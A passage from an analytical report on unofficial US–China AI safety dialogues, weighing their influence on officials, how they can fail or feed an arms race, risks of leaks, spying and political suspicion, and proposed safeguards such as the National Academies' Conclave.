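| Beijing, 2025 | Possibly a contributing cause | Plausibly, through the safety association's scientists |
| Beijing, 2026 | Unproven, with several good rivals | Possibly, on incidents and human control |

The judgement about Washington in 2026 is the firmest, because there is only weak evidence that the dialogues reached the relevant officials, and Mythos fits the timing well as another explanation. New evidence could still change this judgement. For example, a former official might testify that Bessent's staff got the design of the incident channel from a Track 2 paper. That would make it much more likely that the dialogues supplied ideas, but Mythos would still be the more likely reason anyone at the Treasury was reading such papers.

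The main evidence that the dialogues supplied ideas to Washington in 2023–24 is the article that Hass and Kahl published before the nuclear understanding. The anonymous claim that Track 2 put AI on the Woodside agenda is weaker evidence.

China's creation of a national AI safety body in 2025 is the most likely example of a dialogue raising official attention. Scientists who had taken part in IDAIS helped lead the body, and the IDAIS statement from Venice had called for such bodies. But Britain and the United States already had safety institutes, so China might well have created one without the Venice dialogue, perhaps under the same leaders.

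The steadier pattern in China fits Evangelista's theory that foreign ideas have more lasting effects in a centralised state. A simpler explanation is that Xi was in power for the whole period, while the United States changed presidents in January 2025. A change of leader in Beijing would help test whether the concern is established in Chinese institutions or depends mostly on Xi.

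## How can a dialogue fail or do harm?

In most failures, people meet and agree, but officials spend no more time on the problem than before. Unofficial dialogues continued throughout 2025, for instance, while American leaders lost interest in AI risk. A dialogue can also do harm, such as by convincing a government that it must build powerful AI before its rival does.

### Nobody to tell

A participant who wants to brief officials has to find the right ones. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has brought together the ability to test models, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy, and diplomatic coordination. An American who comes home worried about biological misuse might therefore tell a diplomat who can't assess the danger or a technical expert who has no say in foreign policy, and each might assume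 the other was dealing with it.

The right official may also leave. Founders Pledge presents dialogues as insurance against this. If a new president has no interest in talking to a rival, the experts can keep meeting, recruit officials who have just lost their jobs, and hand over their work when the other party returns to power four years later. That may preserve a draft agreement, but it does little to raise government attention in the meantime, and AI can change a lot in four years, which is roughly how long ChatGPT has existed.

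Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told KPBS that Track 2 needs some support from both governments to work. He thinks dialogues can't fill what he sees as a vacuum of leadership, but that they can "buy time" and prepare for later talks.

Political bias makes a change of government more damaging. Founders Pledge thinks some dialogues lean slightly liberal. This could especially hurt efforts to secure a treaty, because Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate. The usual explanation is that Democratic senators tend to support arms control whoever proposes it, while Republican senators tend to vote with their party. A dialogue whose American members know only Democrats would have the least access to the presidents best able to get a treaty ratified. In the worst case, an administration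 could make it difficult to hold dialogues with China at all.

### Do participants expect too much?

Organisers have good reasons to invite people who already agree with them. Guest and colleagues recommend participants who want to solve the problem and will respect the rules of the meeting, which tends to exclude anyone who thinks the problem is imaginary. They also recommend inviting people with a range of views about the other country, including hawks. Following both recommendations is hard because a committed hawk may see little point in attending.

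Kimmel's 2026 poll suggests that people in AI safety dialogues do see the prospects for official talks differently from people who have negotiated with China. One group in the poll had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was involved in current Track 2 work on AI safety. Kimmel asked both to rate twelve possible topics for official talks on a scale of 1 to 5, in two ways:

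- feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, given the many ways in which US–China dialogues fail
- value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI

The veterans scored only nuclear risk and fixing weaknesses in open-source software above 50 per cent for feasibility. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about almost every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

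Four topics ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility and value: help from AI models with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors such as terrorists; and nuclear risk. He thinks the first three ranked well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments mostly want the same thing.

In describing the poll, Kimmel doesn't say how many people answered, so the difference between the groups could depend on a few respondents. People rated topics from 1 to 5, so a score of 50 per cent probably marks the middle of the scale rather than a considered estimate of probability.

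The veterans may be more pessimistic because they have watched talks collapse. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, climate and law-enforcement talks. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the US and China promised not to support the cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies. The promise didn't last, partly because neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

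But the veterans may know less about AI and may be generalising from disputes in which one country's gain was the other's loss. The poll can't settle which group is right. It also doesn't show that dialogues make people too hopeful, because people who expect talks to fail are less likely to join them.

For anyone trying to raise government attention, it may matter more that both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. If serving officials resemble the veterans, they may want to know why talks would go better this time, and a briefing spent entirely on the dangers of AI would not address that.

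### Attention that feeds a race

Anyone who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe is also claiming that AI will be extremely powerful. Guest and colleagues worry that listeners will remember only the claim about power and urge their own side to build faster. Their evidence is anecdotal. They and people they know had repeatedly seen others respond to information about large-scale risks partly by becoming keener to develop AI quickly.

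Governments have reacted similarly to Anthropic's Mythos model. According to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, Chinese officials feared that the United States could use such models as weapons, and asked why Anthropic was denying China access. In July 2026 Trump said he was wary of restrictions that would make the United States "come in second to China". Neither response came from a dialogue, but a scientist who briefs either government on AI cyberattacks should expect a similar reaction.

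Exaggeration makes the problem worse. Missy Cummings, an American expert on autonomous systems whom Founders Pledge quotes, argued that inflated claims about AI could lead other countries to expensively pursue capabilities that may be unachievable. She thought perceived strength in AI might matter as much as actual strength. Fewer capabilities look unachievable in 2026, but a government could still cut corners on safety to close a gap that doesn't exist. A delegate could contribute to this by boasting about her country's models, as could a scientist who overstates the danger to get a minister's attention.

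The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much harm such a misreading can do. The United States renounced biological weapons under President Nixon, but Soviet officials apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, who worked on the Soviet programme and later defected, wrote that they had no doubt American offensive work was continuing, although their spies had found no concrete evidence of it. The Soviet programme became the largest in history. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this. It might have, but officials so sure of a trick could also have dismissed American scientists' reassurances as part of it.

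Theorists disagree about when accurate information about a rival makes a race more dangerous instead of calming it. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) compares two mathematical models. In the first, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a race becomes more dangerous when the competitors know more about each other's capabilities. In the second, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this happens only if a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

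The size of that advantage matters. To use invented numbers, if a slight lead gives one developer a 52 per cent chance of winning, a rival that learns about the lead has little reason to panic. If the same lead gives it a 90 per cent chance, the rival may skip safety tests to catch up. Both models assume that developers behave like single, calculating actors, which real companies and governments seldom do. Organisers therefore can't assume that a frank exchange about capabilities will make either side more careful.

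### A foreign idea

Chinese officials may also come to see AI safety as an American scheme. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The suspicion has some basis, since the US government has cited national security to justify export controls and blacklists.

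Ambitious proposals are especially easy to read this way. Kimmel gives the example of Plan A, a scenario in which governments declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Officials in Beijing could see a pause as an attempt to freeze the race while China was behind.

Chinese research on AI safety makes the idea of catastrophic AI risk look less foreign in China. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from Concordia AI cited in The Korea Times. A scientist in Beijing can now support a warning with work by Chinese colleagues. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year, so companies have been slower than researchers to treat the problem as their own.

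Americans can be just as suspicious of a dialogue's origins. Guest and colleagues note that Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered biased towards communism. President Johnson's administration avoided engaging with Pugwash because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges.

### Leaks, spies and influence

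Participants can accidentally give away secrets. Guest and Williams worry that participants might reveal how to build more dangerous systems, because some safety techniques also make AI more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model easier to steer for good or bad purposes.

Participants might also reveal how advanced their country's AI is. If the American experts keep returning to AI-designed pathogens, their Chinese counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an unreleased American model has become very good at biology. The experts would have drawn attention to the danger, but they would also have alerted China to a possible weapon.

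Guest and colleagues think dialogues spread little additional technical knowledge, since researchers already publish papers and meet at conferences. That seems right for published work, but their argument is less reassuring about unreleased models. Companies that fear leaks may refuse to let their best-informed employees attend.

An unofficial meeting in Singapore in April 2026 drew unwanted attention from the White House. According to La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff at the meeting, which the Carnegie Endowment had organised, and urged the company to give China access to its Mythos model. Anthropic refused. The request wasn't official, but members of the National Security Council were alarmed when they heard about it. Some Trump administration officials took it as another sign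 that Beijing would try every possible route to the model.

自由時報's *美中AI競爭升溫* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report that credits the story to *The New York Times*, describes such exchanges as Track 2 dialogue. In this case the dialogue did get information to the government, since news of a private conversation reached the White House within weeks. But the news was that China wanted the model, which strengthened some officials' belief that they were in a race. The harm was limited, since Trump still agreed to official AI talks when he visited Beijing in May.

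Intelligence officers may also attend. One interviewee told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. Collectors can pass a warning on to their government, and some participants hope they will. But a scientist who thinks many of the other delegates are reporting on her may leave out the details of how her company's model failed, and those details could be the most convincing part of the warning.

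A government can also use unofficial contacts to influence its rival. During the Cold War, the Soviet KGB and the East German Stasi funded peace movements in the West and placed agents in them, through operations called MARS and Friedenskampf ("struggle for peace"). Founders Pledge, which relies on a book by Thomas Rid for this history, says the campaigns extended to citizen diplomacy.

The Reagan administration official who called Pugwash's leaders unwitting tools of the Kremlin could dismiss their arguments without answering them, even though this history doesn't show that Soviet agents controlled Pugwash or that its scientists were wrong about missile defence. American critics could dismiss an AI dialogue in the same way if they learned that a Chinese state body had paid for it. Disinformation is the more direct danger. A delegation could exaggerate its country's military AI to intimidate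 the other side, whose experts might then recommend that their own government speed up its programme.

### Getting in the way of diplomats

Governments may object to private citizens who seem to be making foreign policy. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for Americans to conduct certain diplomatic negotiations with foreign governments without authority. A discussion among experts about AI safety is not such a negotiation, and prosecutions under the Act are extremely rare. A hostile politician could still use the Act to discredit participants, so it is sensible for organisers to make clear that they represent only themselves.

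Participants can also cause practical problems for diplomats. If a former American official suggests a compromise that Washington hasn't approved, Chinese negotiators may later treat it as the starting point for official talks. A foreign government may prefer unofficial visitors to officials, as China's defence minister did when he received Kissinger in 2023. Unofficial meetings can continue for years without official ones following, as happened with US–China dialogues on strategic nuclear weapons.

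### The case against talking to Beijing

Some critics think AI talks with China would not be worthwhile, however carefully they were organised. In their view, Beijing gives up very little in talks and benefits from them even if they achieve nothing. Long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, which Kimmel thinks is almost certainly what China wants in some fields. During the talks, China can present itself as a responsible power and hold off binding rules while its companies catch up.

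The United States may even have to make concessions just to get China to talk, which Guest and Williams note is something American policymakers sometimes complain about. The Chinese officials who went to Geneva in 2024 hoped to get export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An American government that became worried enough about AI safety might be tempted to give China advanced chips, which it could use immediately, in exchange for safety promises it could later ignore.

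Critics also point out that the two sides use the same words for different things. When Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, an American scientist could have heard a warning about systems that escape human control, while a Chinese official might have been thinking of technology that foreign governments can't cut off or use against China. Experts who sign a statement containing such words may tell their governments about an agreement that doesn't exist.

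Critics also distrust China because it has been slow to enforce earlier promises on trade and cyber theft, and because its companies have used the outputs of American models to train their own, a practice known as distillation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that he wasn't sure China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

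The argument extends to dialogues meant to raise government attention, which could do harm even if they are completely honest and alarm officials equally in both countries. American scientists could take their concerns to Congress and the press, and voters may then demand limits on AI. Chinese leaders face less public scrutiny, so they could hear the same warning and carry on. The dialogue would then have slowed the United States and helped China take the lead.

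Kimmel accepts many of these points but doesn't think they rule out cooperation. He would leave export controls to the economic talks that already cover them. He expects no agreement on censorship and thinks Washington should develop countermeasures at home. That still leaves dangers to both countries, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned talks in May, he likewise emphasised keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

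Others reply that talks don't require trust. The Korea Times argues that each government needs only to see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, so that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for recklessness. The former American officials in Chow's report also expect Washington to learn from the talks. This is a good answer if the Chinese participants are informative, but Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogues were much less open than the Americans.

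The disagreement over terms is also a reason to hold unofficial talks, since experts can compare definitions before officials sign anything. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue produced an AI glossary for this purpose. A glossary can help two people see that they mean different things by "controllable", but their governments may still want different things once the terms are clear.

The critics are right to oppose trading access to AI chips for promises that nobody can check. Their case is weaker against Track 2, because private citizens can't lift export controls, and an official doesn't concede anything to China by learning that a model could help terrorists.

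The risk that one country will restrain itself while its rival does not is harder to address. Dialogue participants could reduce it by recommending measures that help a country even if its rival does nothing, such as protecting models from theft. Other measures help less when one country acts alone. If only the United States screened orders for synthetic DNA, for example, a terrorist could order from a supplier elsewhere.

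Some American politicians in both parties are receptive to the talks. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that he supported them, and Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, was open to them. An organiser who assumed that only Democrats would listen could overlook a useful Republican ally.

### Which safeguards work?

Guest and colleagues, Guest and Williams, and Founders Pledge recommend precautions against most of these harms, but none describes a test of any precaution in an AI dialogue.

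| Possible harm | Suggested safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners become more interested in AI's power than its dangers | Keep the discussion on safety and away from military uses | Reasoning and anecdotes |
| A risk looks like a foreign or partisan idea | Use neutral or mixed funders; invite people from several countries | Pugwash's loss of credibility over Eaton's money |
| Participants leak technical knowledge or capabilities | Exclude risky topics; rely on published research | Reasoning only |
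| Intelligence officers collect information | Warn participants beforehand that others may report what they say | Practitioners' experience |
| A delegation spreads false claims | Demand evidence; debrief participants; compare claims across dialogues | Practitioners' experience |
| Unofficial talks interfere with official ones | Keep governments informed | Practitioners' experience |

Guest and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their advice, which draws on three earlier series or events found through an informal search: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and a set of workshops on AI ethics. They also used handbooks on Track 2 diplomacy, which mostly concern violent conflicts, and their own knowledge of AI governance. This is a reasonable way to write a first guide, but it can't show how often a safeguard succeeds.

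The evidence on funding is the most persuasive, because Pugwash actually lost access. But it shows only that the wrong funder can do damage. A neutral funder may not prevent that damage, since some people also accused Pugwash of being too anti-communist.

Some safeguards would hinder the dialogues that seem to have achieved the most. If organisers had avoided military applications, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams couldn't have discussed human control of nuclear weapons. Inviting other countries may make a meeting look less like a contest between two powers, but it can also favour one of them. In the figures Guest and colleagues used, seven of the ten countries that produced the most AI research were clear American allies, and the other three were China, the United States and India.

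Keeping the guest list private protects participants from attacks at home, but outsiders may distrust a meeting they know little about. Paul Berg, the main organiser of the Asilomar conference, thought inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate.

Restricting the agenda can also make a warning less convincing. Guest and Williams consider it fairly safe to discuss audits of AI models, red lines and published research on deceptive models, but riskier to discuss dangerous behaviour in unreleased systems or the details of how companies protect their models. Yet an official may find a new, unpublished laboratory finding more convincing than research that is already public.

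Organisers could test some of these precautions cheaply. They could ask participants before and after a meeting how they would divide an extra $100 million between making AI more capable and making it safer. If the average share for capability rose, the meeting probably did harm, even if participants sounded worried about the risks. To test a debriefing, organisers could record which claims participants believed before and after it, then check a year later which of those claims had turned out to be false.

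### Too many separate conversations

Dialogue organisers also fail to learn from each other. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies' Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* reports that leading Chinese AI experts have been invited to several dialogues on similar topics, while other important subjects go undiscussed. Organisers have no systematic way to share what they learn or to brief policymakers together. An American official might therefore hear the same warning about military AI from three delegations and nothing about biological misuse.

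The Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks is an attempt to fix this. Founders Pledge made a grant to set it up at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The plan is for organisers of unofficial American dialogues with China, Russia and India to meet in Washington twice a year with their main funders and officials from the State Department, the Defense Department, the National Security Council and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

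This could help with several of the problems above. Officials would have regular chances to hear about the dialogues, and an institution that works with both parties should keep its contacts better than one former appointee can. Organisers could also compare notes on suspicious claims. If Chinese delegates made the same unlikely boast in the same words at four dialogues, an organiser who had attended only one could not know.

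Sharing information across dialogues has drawbacks, though. Organisers intend to respect each dialogue's privacy rules, but people who compare several meetings can still work out who made an anonymous remark, especially if the same few Chinese experts attend them all. Those experts might speak less freely if they knew that the organisers regularly met American defence officials. Some duplication is also useful, because a claim is easier to believe when separate groups have heard it independently.

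Founders Pledge's announcement describes plans and expected benefits, not results. A fair test of the Conclave would be whether officials who attend later ask for briefings on subjects they had previously ignored.
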